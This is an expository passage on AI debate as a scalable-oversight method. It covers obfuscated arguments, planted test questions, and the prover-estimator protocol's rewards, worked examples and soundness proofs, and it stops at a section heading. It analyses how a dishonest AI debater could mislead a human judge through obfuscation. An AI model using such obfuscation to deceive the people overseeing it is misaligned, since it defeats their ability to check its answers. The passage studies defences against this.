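### What the honest debater has to produce

The protocol also covers problems for which Alice must first find a solution, such as a research plan. She then has to write out in full a justification that people could check step by step if they had enough time, though the judge needs to check only a small part of it.

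In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice and illustrate it with code review. Alice would have to document how and why every piece of her program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism from Bob in advance. In recursive debate, she explains only the parts that Bob disputes. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes ten splits deep, she states 100 subclaims, while the full tree has ten billion at its lowest level.

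The midpoint protocol also requires this work. Alice states only a few midpoints, but to know them she must have run the whole program in steps small enough for the judge to check.

The theorems also assume that the debaters predict human judgement accurately. The theorems allow for random disagreement between people, but not for systematic mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as future work in their conference slides.

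### Short computations for an AI, long ones for a person

Brown-Cohen (2024) considers in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* what happens when an AI system can solve a problem in a few steps that people cannot judge. For example, a model might have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while a justification that people could check would be about as long as the data. It is widely believed that any computation can be translated into another form with at most a polynomial increase in length, so a version that people can check should exist. But if the length is raised to the hundredth power, ten steps for the AI become 10^100 for a person.

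Brown-Cohen describes this gap with two oracles, one for human judgement and one for the AI's knowledge. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The AI oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some others. A longer computation that uses only human judgement can reproduce each of the AI oracle's answers.

Suppose the AI needs 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, Alice expands only that one, and Bob picks one of the resulting steps for the judge. Alice writes 2,000 steps in total. With k levels and t steps at each level, she writes roughly k × t steps instead of t^k.

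This recursive protocol allows obfuscation because Alice can write "yes" or "no" where the AI oracle would answer "I don't know". In the worst case, exactly one of her 1,000 answers is wrong and neither debater knows which. This happens with the number known to be composite from the 2020 discussion if Alice claims "no factor" for every interval. Bob then has to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of finding the error, which brings the work back to a million steps. This cannot happen when Alice writes out the full human-checkable computation, because both debaters can predict the answer to every question in it.

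### Testing Alice with planted questions

Brown-Cohen proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question in dispute. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, about the factors of the product. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy commits to an answer, Bob may make his question the new topic of the debate and can expose any error in the answer. If the copy says "I don't know", Bob has to pick a step from Alice's original argument.

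This works only if Bob can create questions along with secret information, which cryptographers call a trapdoor, that lets him answer them. Alice must also be unable to tell these planted questions from the ones that come up in real debates. Otherwise, she could bluff on the real ones and admit ignorance on the planted ones.

Neither debater states a probability in this protocol, because the only answers are "yes", "no" and "I don't know". Probability matters only for how Bob draws his planted questions, which have to look like a random sample of the real ones.

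For some kinds of question, planting is infeasible. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a string of bits that looks random, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input for a given string. Suppose Alice claims to solve problems in which she is given x and must find a w such that x and w together produce a fixed string, which is the same for every problem. To plant such a problem, Bob would have to find a matching x and w himself, which is also infeasible. Planting is easy if each problem has its own target string, because Bob can pick x and w at random, compute the string they produce and use it as the target.

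Brown-Cohen also considers restricting the problems so that each type is roughly as common as its opposite, which would always allow planting. Bob could then pick any proposed solution and run the check on it. If the solution passes, he poses the original problem, and if it fails, he poses the opposite one, so he has a solution either way. However, the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. For example, a computer can quickly tell whether a network contains a route of at most k steps between two points, but nobody knows a fast general method for telling whether it contains a route of more than k steps that visits no point twice. The restriction would therefore require debaters to solve problems that are too hard for them.

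In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested that weaker forms of obfuscation are common but easier to handle. If Alice is asked for the best item of some kind, she may give the best she has found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually find a better one with more computing time. Factoring is different because there is almost no partial progress before a factor is found.

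A reader objected that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know" to every planted question. One of the researchers replied that this would count against Alice only if the planted questions were provably about as hard as the real ones, and that the team did not know how to usefully formalise that similarity. So they could not make this protocol work, but they had a different one with better properties, which they expected to publish soon.

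## June 2025: the prover-estimator protocol, step by step

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a short overview of the new protocol, which appeared in June 2025. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability of each one, and Alice picks one to pursue. The main theorem in the first version of the technical paper contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. The moves and rewards below come from the corrected paper.

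### The moves

The protocol fixes three things before the debate: the number of splits d, the rule that combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, and a number ρ (rho), which limits how much small errors in the subclaim answers can change the answer to the claim.

Suppose the question is whether most of three trials found that a drug works. All three did, so the true answer is yes. The judge can rule on any single trial, so the question needs to be split only once, and d is 1. The combination rule is a majority vote.

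Alice opens by answering yes or no. Bob then states the probability that the true answer is yes. After that come the rounds, which count down from d to 0. Every round except the last has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
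4. A source of random numbers that neither debater controls draws one combination according to Bob's probabilities. The combination rule turns it into a yes or no for the current claim, and Alice's reward depends on how this compares with Bob's earlier probability.
5. Alice picks one subclaim as the next round's topic. Bob's probability for it follows from what he said in step 3.

In round 0, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high, and then the judge rules on the claim. This is the judge's only ruling. The evidence for this last claim comes from a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, so Alice cannot adapt it to how the debate went. Cross-examination in the 2020 experiments used a similar technique.

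Alice doesn't have to say which subclaims are true. When she splits a claim, she asserts only that the correct answers to the subclaims combine to give the correct answer to the claim. If one of the three trials had failed, she could still list all three. If Bob then gave the failed trial a probability of 0.9, she could pick it and say that 0.9 is too high.

### Why Bob states a joint distribution

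In step 3, Bob outputs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Three subclaims have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. The probability of a single subclaim, called its marginal probability, is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations in which that subclaim is true.

The marginal probabilities alone would not determine how likely Bob thinks the main claim is. Suppose he gives each of the three trials a marginal probability of 0.6. Each of these joint distributions fits:

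| Bob's joint distribution | Probability that most trials succeeded |
|---|---|
| All three succeeded: 0.4. Exactly one did: 0.2 for each trial | 0.4 |
| All three succeeded: 0.6. None did: 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The three results are independent | 0.648 |
| Exactly two succeeded: 0.3 for each pair. None did: 0.1 | 0.9 |

If Bob stated only the three marginals, he could claim afterwards to have meant any value from 0.4 to 0.9. The joint distribution commits him to one value, which the protocol can compare with the probability he gave earlier.

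It also solves a difficulty from the 2020 debates, where ten credences of 90% did not determine the probability that all ten steps held. With a joint distribution, Bob can give a probability of 10% to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false step, and zero to everything else. Each step then has a marginal probability of 90%, but the probability that all ten hold is zero.

The 2020 rules achieved something similar by making debaters take earlier answers as given. In the 2025 overview, Bob's estimate for a subclaim can also depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of each combination of true and false subclaims.

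### The rewards

Alice's payoff is an initial reward plus one reward per round. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum.

The initial reward depends on a random draw that comes up yes with the probability Bob gave and no otherwise. Alice receives r^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer and nothing if it doesn't. Here r = 1/ρ, so r is 2/3 when ρ = 1.5.

In round k, Alice receives

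r^k × a × (o − p)

- k is the number of the round, counting down from d to 0.
- a is the direction Alice stated: +1 for "too low", 0 for "about right" and −1 for "too high".
- o is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the last round it is the judge's ruling. In earlier rounds it comes from the combination drawn from Bob's new joint distribution.
- p is the probability Bob had already given for the current claim.

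The formula works like a bet in which Bob's probability p is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is yes. Alice buys a ticket at his price if she says "too low", sells him one if she says "too high", and makes no bet if she says "about right". The factor r^k sets the size of the bet.

Bob has a reason to be accurate because Alice can bet in either direction. Suppose a claim in the last round has a 70% chance of a yes, and Alice knows it. If Bob says 0.5, she buys at that price and gains 0.2 on average. If he says 0.9, she sells and again gains 0.2 on average. Only a price of 0.7 leaves her without a profitable bet. If she always had to buy, Bob would set the price at 1.

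Alice must state the direction of her bet before she sees Bob's new distribution. Suppose Bob gives a claim probability 0.8 and then, after reading the subclaims, revises it to 0.7 or 0.9, equally often and in a way Alice can't predict. If she bets in advance, she gains nothing on average. If she could wait for his revision, she would gain 0.1 times the stake every time, and Bob would lose reward whenever he learned something from the subclaims.

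Before the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimates only with each other. A reward of zero in one of these rounds can mean that he was right both times or that he made the same error twice. An error he carries through to the last round, round 0, is checked against the judge's ruling.

The initial reward gives Alice a reason to answer correctly. If Bob's probabilities are accurate throughout, she gains nothing from the bets, whether her answer is true or false. But an accurate Bob says 1 when the true answer is yes, so Alice's initial reward is r^(d+1) for answering yes and nothing for answering no.

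### A debate about three trials

For a majority of three true subclaims, ρ is 1.5. At least two of the three must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the average number of wrong ones is 3ε, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 1.5ε.

With r = 2/3 and d = 1, the initial reward is (2/3)² = 4/9, or 0.444. The stake is 2/3 in round 1 and 1 in round 0. Alice answers yes and stays honest throughout. Since the main claim and all three subclaims are true, she says "too low" in both rounds. The table gives her average reward for four ways Bob might play.

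| Bob's probabilities | Initial reward | Round 1 | Round 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the main claim, then 1 for each trial | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 0.4, then 1 for each trial | 0.178 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.578 |
| 0.4, then 0.6 for each trial | 0.178 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.578 |
| 0.4, then 1/3 for each trial | 0.178 | −0.267 | 0.667 | 0.578 |

In the first row, Bob is honest. The draw from his probability of 1 is always yes, which matches Alice's answer, so she gets the full 4/9. In round 1, his joint distribution assigns probability 1 to all three trials having succeeded, so the outcome is 1 and her reward is 2/3 × (1 − 1) = 0. The judge then confirms whichever trial she picks, so the difference is again 1 − 1 = 0.

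In the other three rows, Bob starts by saying 0.4. The draw matches Alice's answer only 40% of the time, so her initial reward averages 0.4 × 4/9 = 0.178. Bob loses 0.267 less than he would by being honest, but his probability for a true claim is too low by 0.6.

In the second row, Bob corrects himself in round 1 and says all three trials certainly succeeded. His new distribution gives an outcome of 1, while his earlier probability was 0.4. Alice said 0.4 was too low, so she receives 2/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4. In round 0, Bob's probability for the chosen trial is right, so she gets nothing more.

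In the third row, he stays consistent by using the first joint distribution from the earlier table, in which all three trials succeeded with probability 0.4 and otherwise exactly one did. A majority then has probability 0.4, as he said at the start, so Alice's reward in round 1 averages 2/3 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0. But his marginal probability for each trial is 0.6. Alice picks any trial and says "too low", the judge rules that it succeeded, and she receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

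In the fourth row, Bob exaggerates further. He says that exactly one trial succeeded and that each is equally likely to be the one. His claim rules out a majority, so Alice gets 2/3 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.267 in round 1. But his marginal probability for each trial is only 1/3, so she gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.667 in the last round.

All three dishonest strategies leave Bob 0.133 worse off than honesty. He does even worse if he says 0.4 and then treats the trials as independent, with 0.6 for each, which gives a majority a probability of 0.648. Alice then earns 2/3 × (0.648 − 0.4) = 0.165 in round 1 for the inconsistency and another 0.4 from the judge's ruling, for a total of 0.743.

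Alice's choice of trial makes no difference in the four rows of the table, because Bob spreads his doubt evenly. Suppose instead that he is sure the third trial succeeded, and gives a probability of 0.4 that the first two both succeeded and 0.6 that they both failed. The probability that a majority succeeded is still 0.4, so he is consistent in round 1. If Alice picks the first or second trial, she wins 0.6 in the last round and ends with 0.778. If she picks the third, she wins nothing in that round and ends with 0.178. Alice's honest strategy in the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is therefore to pick the subclaim for which Bob's marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

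These figures are averages over the random draws, so a single debate can turn out differently. In the second row, Alice ends with 0.844 if the initial draw matches her answer and 0.4 if it does not. The 0.4 is less than she would have ended with if Bob had been honest.

### Why the stakes grow

In the example, the stake rises from 2/3 in round 1 to 1 in round 0. Suppose it stayed at 2/3. An honest Bob would still leave Alice with 0.444. If he said 0.4 and then corrected himself, she would get 0.578 as before. If he stayed consistent, she would win only 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.267 in the last round, for a total of 0.444, so he would do no worse than by being honest. If he exaggerated further and gave each trial 1/3, she would end with 0.178 − 0.267 + 0.444 = 0.356, so he would do better by lying than by telling the truth.

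An error can shrink each time a claim is split. Bob was off by 0.6 on the main claim, but he could support this with an error of only 0.4 on each trial, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. After four such splits, the initial error of 0.6 could have shrunk to about 0.12 on the final claim. Each split can divide the error by at most ρ, so the protocol multiplies the stake by ρ from one round to the next. Bob's penalty for an error is then at least as large later as it would have been at once.

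The general proof adds this up over all rounds. Let E_k be the size of Bob's error on the claim debated in round k. In that round, honest Alice gains r^k × E_k, minus r^k times the chance that Bob's new joint distribution produces the wrong outcome. This chance is at most ρ × E_(k−1), where E_(k−1) is his largest error on any subclaim, and Alice carries that subclaim into the next round. Since r × ρ = 1, this loss is at most r^(k−1) × E_(k−1), which is exactly what she gains from the error in the next round. In the last round, the judge's ruling exposes any remaining error. The losses therefore cancel against later gains, and her total reward is at least r^d × E_d, where E_d is Bob's error on the original question.

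By making that error, Bob reduced her initial reward by r^(d+1) × E_d. This is less than r^d × E_d whenever ρ is greater than 1, so Alice's total is at least

r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × E_d

For the three trials, this is 0.444 + 0.222 × 0.6 = 0.578. The lowest value is r^(d+1), which Alice gets when Bob is honest. The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest Alice averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1), no matter how much computation Bob has, if her argument meets the condition on ρ and she can answer every subclaim.

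With four splits and ρ = 1.5, the initial reward is worth 0.132, and the stakes in the five rounds are 0.198, 0.296, 0.444, 0.667 and 1. So Alice's guaranteed minimum of 0.132 is small compared with what she can win or lose in the last round.

The 2025 overview explained the growth differently. It numbered the rounds upward and multiplied the stakes each round by a factor r, which had to be greater than 2. With r = 3, the first four stakes would be 3, 9, 27 and 81. The fourth is more than the first three combined, so Alice wins back everything she may have lost when Bob or the judge finally tells the truth. This reasoning does not work for ρ = 1.5, because the final stake of 1 is less than the sum of the previous four, about 1.6. The corrected proof needs only the cancellation between neighbouring rounds.

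### What Bob no longer has to find

In the recursive debates of 2018 and 2020, Bob had to choose which part of Alice's argument to attack. Li and colleagues note that finding a flawed subclaim can take far more computation than producing the subclaims, for example if finding the flaw requires factoring RSA-2048.

In the new protocol, Bob only has to give a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice chooses which subclaim to debate next, and she wins a bet only if she can identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. When an argument has a flaw that neither of them can find, she has no reliable way to do this, and Bob wins.

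In 2020, a dishonest debater could say without penalty that each of ten steps was 90% likely to be true but that the conclusion was false. Suppose Bob says this in the prover-estimator protocol about an argument whose ten steps are all true. Alice picks any step, says that 0.9 is too low, and wins 0.1 when the judge confirms the step. If one of the ten steps is false and she cannot tell which, the same bet has a 90% chance of winning 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so its average gain is zero.

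The judge rules on only one step and does not have to tell these two cases apart. Alice's average reward over many debates differs between sound and obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the payoff of a single debate as an imperfect indication of who was right. Training can use such a payoff, but it is much less useful to someone who needs a verdict on one particular answer.

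A win of 0.1 may also be too little. With ρ = 1.5 and one split, Bob would leave Alice 0.444 if he were honest, but he leaves her only 0.1 if he says 0 for the conclusion and 0.9 for each step. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails does not meet the condition for ρ = 1.5, and Bob can exploit that failure to meet the condition even when every step is true.

Suppose Alice has written a large program and Bob is reviewing it. Bob often cannot find the bugs, but he can estimate from the program's structure where they are likely to be and ask for tests of those parts. Alice has to supply enough tests that the program probably works even if Bob has some doubt about each one. If her code is so tangled that neither of them can locate its faults, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

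In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the change as an asymmetry in control, since the prover both writes the subclaims and chooses among them. They call the estimator a trusted agent, but the guarantee for an honest Alice does not require trusting Bob, because it holds against every possible Bob, including one who misstates every probability.

Bob also no longer argues for the opposite answer. He gives only probabilities, and when Alice's answer is true and she argues for it honestly, the best he can do is agree and lose r^(d+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the exchange of argument and counterargument among the features of the 2018 debates that their protocol lacks, and they hope later work can combine the two approaches. In the holiday example from 2018, Bob could answer the passport objection by mentioning the expedited service. As an estimator, he could only give the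 objection a low probability, and the judge would learn about the service only if Alice mentioned it.

The debaters write about as much as in recursive debate. With ten subclaims per split and four splits, Alice writes 40 subclaims, and Bob states one initial probability and four joint distributions. Bob's part is larger than it looks because each distribution covers 1,024 combinations of true and false subclaims.

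## Why a dishonest prover gains nothing: probabilities the prover cannot beat

An honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. Soundness concerns an Alice who answers falsely. Even if Bob cannot find the flaw in her argument, he can state probabilities that leave her no bet she can expect to gain from.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice answers yes to a question whose true answer is no. She splits the claim into ten subclaims, all of which must hold. Nine are true, one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. To keep the example short, the judge can rule on any one of the ten, so one split is enough. With ρ = 1.5, the stakes are again 2/3 in round 1 and 1 in round 0.

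Bob knows that the answer is no, just as he can know that RSA-2048 is composite without knowing its factors. He gives the main claim a probability of 0, so Alice's false answer earns no initial reward. When he sees the subclaims, he states a joint distribution in which exactly one of the ten, chosen at random, is false. This agrees with his earlier 0, so Alice also gets nothing in round 1.

That leaves the last round, where each subclaim has a marginal probability of 0.9. If Alice says this is too low, she gains nothing on average, because she wins 0.1 nine times for each time she loses 0.9. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses swap, and the average is still zero. Choosing a different subclaim doesn't help her, since she knows no more about one than about another.

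Alice still gains nothing on average if the judge cannot yet rule on the subclaims and she splits two more times. A true subclaim then splits into ten true ones, and the false one into nine true ones and a false one. Bob does not know which kind Alice chose. He gave the chosen subclaim a probability of 0.9, so he says that its ten parts are all true with probability 0.9, and that otherwise exactly one random part is false. Each part then has a probability of 0.99, and after the third split each has a probability of 0.999. In the recursive debates of 2020, Alice would have won this debate 999 times out of 1,000. Here she still picks a true claim 999 times out of 1,000, but she wins only 0.001 each time and loses 0.999 in the remaining case.

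### Ten separate credences

Bob's figure of 0.9 for each subclaim is correct, but he also has to say how the subclaims are related. If he treats them as independent, his figures imply a probability of 0.9^10, or 0.349, for the main claim, which he has already put at 0. Alice, expecting this, says that 0 is too low and gets 2/3 × 0.349 = 0.232 on average.

He could try to remove the contradiction by changing one of his numbers. The table gives Alice's average reward for her false answer in each case.

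| Bob's probabilities | Initial reward | Round 1 | Round 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for the main claim, then exactly one false subclaim at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, then 0.9 for each subclaim independently | 0 | 0.232 | 0 | 0.232 |
| 0.349, then 0.9 for each independently | 0.155 | 0 | 0 | 0.155 |
| 0, then 0.5 for each independently | 0 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.401 |

In the third row, Bob raises his first probability to fit the others, so he partly accepts a false answer. In the fourth, he lowers the credences until they make a true conclusion almost impossible, and Alice wins 0.4 by betting on any subclaim. He loses nothing only in the first row, because there he states what he knows but cannot express in ten separate numbers: if nine of the subclaims are true, the tenth is false.

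Li and colleagues point out that when a conclusion depends on n claims all being true, one error at a random place overturns the conclusion but lowers the probability of each claim by only 1/n. With 100 claims, Bob would give each a probability of 0.99 if he knew that exactly one was false but not which one, and 1 if he knew that all were true.

### Figures that Alice cannot tell from the truth

In the example, neither debater knew anything about where the flaw was, but debaters usually have some idea. Alice may suspect the longest subclaim, or know from experience that one kind of step often goes wrong. Bob's probabilities then have to reflect every such clue Alice could use.

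Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with the concept of indistinguishability. Imagine a large number of questions and, for each one, two lists of answers to Alice's subclaims. One list contains the true answers, and a random draw from Bob's joint distribution produces the other. A test is a calculation that takes the question, a list of answers and Bob's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test Alice could carry out,

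| average result on the true answers − average result on Bob's draws | < δ

where δ is a small number fixed in advance. One such test returns 1 if the third subclaim is true and 0 otherwise. In the ten-subclaim example, it averages 0.9 on Bob's draws. It also averages 0.9 on the true answers, provided that the flaw is equally often in each place across the questions. Another test returns 1 if all ten subclaims hold, and averages 0 on both lists. Bob's independent credences pass the first test but fail the second, by 0.349.

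The idea comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it is called outcome indistinguishability. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) consider a predictor that gives each person in a population probabilities for some outcome. The predictions should be reliable within many overlapping groups at once. In debate, a question with its subclaims corresponds to a person, and the tests available to Alice correspond to the groups.

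Alice sees Bob's probabilities before she picks a subclaim, so the tests must be able to use them too. An example from Dwork and colleagues shows why. Two people each have a 50% chance of some outcome, and a predictor gives one a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. The average prediction is right, but if Bob did this with two claims, Alice would say "too low" about the 0 and "too high" about the 1, and would gain 0.5 on average each time.

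Indistinguishability limits what Alice can win. In every round except the last, her reward depends on the difference between Bob's new distribution and the probability he gave earlier. The proof compares each of these with the truth:

- Replacing the draw from Bob's new distribution with the true answers changes Alice's average reward by less than δ, because calculating the reward is one of the tests.
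- Alice's choice of subclaim and direction is also something she calculates, so it is a test of Bob's earlier distribution. Her average gain from betting on that earlier probability against the true answer is therefore less than δ as well.

Together these limit her average reward to less than 2δ per round. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's new distribution. The argument depends on the rule that a copy of Alice supplies the evidence without having seen the debate. The copy gives the same evidence however the debate went, so Bob's probabilities have one fixed set of answers to match.

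Under the corrected reward formula, Alice can usually be right about the direction of Bob's errors and still gain nothing on average. In the ten-subclaim example, "too low" is the right direction nine times out of ten, but her average gain is zero. Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, that her guesses will be no better than a coin flip, therefore describes her average winnings better than the accuracy of her guesses.

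### A calculation that nobody can run

The proof must still show that such probabilities exist and that Bob can produce them without using vastly more computation than Alice. It constructs them by online gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to a set of numbers, each reducing an error found in the previous version.

Bob starts by giving every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. With ten subclaims, each combination has a probability of 1/1,024, and each subclaim has a probability of 0.5. Then someone looks for a test that Alice could use to tell Bob's probabilities from the truth. One such test is whether the third subclaim is true, which averages 0.9 on the true answers and 0.5 on combinations drawn from Bob's probabilities. The correction makes every combination in which the third subclaim is true slightly more probable, then rescales all the probabilities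 so they sum to 1. After enough such corrections, each subclaim has a probability close to 0.9. Testing whether all ten are true may still reveal a difference, and the correction for it lowers the probability of the combination in which they are. If Alice has a useful suspicion about long subclaims, a test based on it will reveal a difference until Bob's probabilities account for it. The procedure stops when no test finds a difference of δ or more.

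The process has to stop after a bounded number of corrections. By a standard theorem about online gradient descent, the average size of the differences found in T corrections is at most 3√(2^q)/√T, where 2^q is the number of combinations. Every correction uses a difference of at least δ, so there can be at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections. For ten subclaims and δ = 0.01, that is about 92 million, however difficult the subclaims are.

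Nobody can run this procedure on the problems for which it is needed, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. Each correction requires comparing Bob's figures with the true answers, and neither debater can find those answers for intervals that may contain a factor of RSA-2048. But the answers are needed only to decide which corrections to make. Someone who had the answers could write down the list of corrections once, and Bob could then apply it to a new question from the same source without knowing any answers. He would only have to run the tests on the list, which consist of calls to Alice's strategy and some arithmetic. The proof describes Bob as a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations called gates, each of which may also call Alice.

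The proof therefore shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training may not find him, because it has no access to the list and has to rely on the rewards from actual debates.

### How much larger than Alice is Bob?

The soundness part of the main theorem states that for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

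Here η is a margin that can be made as small as desired by making Bob larger. The first term is her initial reward, and η bounds her total winnings from bets over all rounds. The bound holds whether or not her argument meets the condition on ρ, and even if she cannot answer her own subclaims.

Suppose a majority of ten subclaims decides each claim, and all ten are true. Five of them must be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 2. With four splits (d = 4), 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/32, or 0.031. Alice can average 0.031 + η if she is right about every question, but at most 0.019 + η if she is right about 60% of them.

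A Bob who cannot locate flaws could instead choose subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate. If a tree of this size has one flaw, he would reach it in one debate out of 10,000, so the debates would provide almost no training signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the larger difference in average reward between honest and dishonest play a main advantage of their protocol.

Bob's size is of the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. The exponential factor is the product of three factors of 2^q, which arise because the number of corrections grows with the number of combinations, each correction changes the probability of every combination, and Bob has to output all of them. The table shows how quickly the part that depends on q grows.

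| Subclaims per split (q) | Combinations | q × 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 11 billion |

The other factors are also large. η must be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, to be smaller than the reward for being right about an additional 5% of questions. With ten subclaims, four splits and a question of 10,000 bits, which is less than a page of text, the formula gives about 7 × 10^20 gates, leaving out an unstated constant factor. The complete tree of subclaims has only 10,000 claims at its lowest level. If the debaters could write out and check this tree, they would need far less computation than the Bob in the proof.

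Brown-Cohen and colleagues nevertheless describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is a normal use of the word in complexity theory. They treat q as a constant, so the factor of 11 billion does not grow with the problem, whereas the tree grows by a factor of ten with every split. If η shrinks in step with the initial reward, a debate with these figures starts to take less work than writing out the tree at about 57 splits. The theorem thus establishes a difference in growth rates, but gives no reason to expect debate to take less work at the sizes people would use in practice.

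Narrower splits reduce the exponential factor but need more rounds. Instead of splitting a claim into ten that must all hold, Alice can use four successive splits into two. Each additional split divides the initial reward by ρ again, and η has to shrink with the reward.

Cryptography offers some evidence about whether the exponential complexity is avoidable. When a few bits of information about a secret leak, cryptographers ask whether a simulator could produce fake bits that no observer from a given family can tell from the real ones. For ℓ leaked bits and a permitted difference of ε, Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, built a simulator about 2^ℓ/ε² times as complex as the observers. They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no simulator can be less complex if it uses the observers only as black boxes and meets one further mild restriction.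 Dwork and colleagues connect this problem to their predictors and conclude that a predictor cannot in general be more efficient than the tests it must pass.

In debate, the truth values of the q subclaims correspond to the leaked bits, Alice to the observers and Bob to the simulator. By analogy, if Bob has to withstand arbitrary tests, his size would have to grow at least as fast as 2^q. The proof's 2^(3q) leaves room for improvement. An earlier algorithm by Dwork and co-authors needs computation that grows more slowly with the number of combinations, but also grows with the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks. For ten subclaims, the slower growth would reduce the computation by a factor of around 1,000, while the dependence on the weights would increase it by a factor of perhaps billions.

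The debate game may be easier for Bob than the cryptographic problem. Alice's payoff depends only on the combined answer to the current claim and on the one subclaim she picks, so Bob does not need to withstand every possible test. He may also be able to describe his distribution briefly. For example, "exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one" describes a distribution that would take 1,024 entries to list in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether Bob's size has a matching lower bound when ρ stays constant.

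Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether small Bob circuits were too weak a result to matter in practice. She replied that she had always been more concerned about honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, since a judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

### Why Bob has to move second

The soundness theorem starts from a fixed strategy for Alice and constructs a Bob for that strategy. If Alice learns something new, such as a better rule for spotting false subclaims, that Bob's probabilities may no longer be good enough. An honest Alice, by contrast, has one strategy that succeeds against every Bob, so she can commit to it before knowing whom she will face.

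Game theorists call a solution with this order of moves a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice, the leader, commits to the strategy that earns her the most given that Bob, the follower, will see it and play his best response. In training, Bob would therefore need time to adapt each time Alice changes. A dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does, would make this order unnecessary.

A second theorem puts the two guarantees together. In every such equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a number chosen in advance. The argument compares two payoffs. If Alice is wrong about a share γ of the questions, Bob can hold her to about (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1). By answering honestly, she could have earned about 1/ρ^(d+1). Since she is the leader and chooses the better-paying strategy, γ must be small. The 5ε is the sum of the approximations:

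- 2ε for questions where she cannot answer every subclaim or her argument is too sensitive to small errors
- ε for what she can still win from Bob's imperfect probabilities
- 2ε because both debaters play only approximately optimally.

With ε = 0.01, Alice is right about more than 95% of the questions, provided that each of the two requirements on her arguments fails for at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them. In the example with ρ = 2 and four splits, this is 0.01/32, or one question in 3,200. Failures have to be this rare because Alice could lose as much as 1 in a single failed debate, while she gains 0.031 on average from an honest one.

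Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has worked. In the same example, if she averages 0.030 against a Bob who plays nearly as well as possible, the soundness bound implies that she answers about 95% of the questions correctly. This inference depends on Bob's strength, because an Alice who is right only half the time gets an initial reward of about 0.016 and would also average 0.030 if a weaker Bob let her win another 0.014 on her bets.

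### A guarantee for many questions together

The theorems hold on average over the distribution of questions used in training, so they guarantee little about any one question. Suppose the flaw in Alice's ten-subclaim argument is in the seventh subclaim. If she always picks the third and says 0.9 is too low, she wins 0.1 on this question every time, even though her answer is false. Her gain averages out to zero only over many questions with flaws in different places.

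Bob could avoid the loss on this question only by knowing that the third subclaim is true. His 0.9 was a reasonable probability for a subclaim he could not assess, but each subclaim is either true or false. Indistinguishability is therefore a property of his probabilities over the whole mix of questions, much as a forecaster's calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

The equilibrium theorem has the same limitation. When ε is 0.01, it allows wrong answers to up to 5% of the questions and does not restrict which ones. If 3% of the questions concern one subject, Alice could be wrong about all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that an analysis of averages was necessary, but left proving this formally as an open problem. Li and colleagues later obtained a guarantee for each question with a different protocol for the same class of problems.

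### If Alice knows where the flaw is

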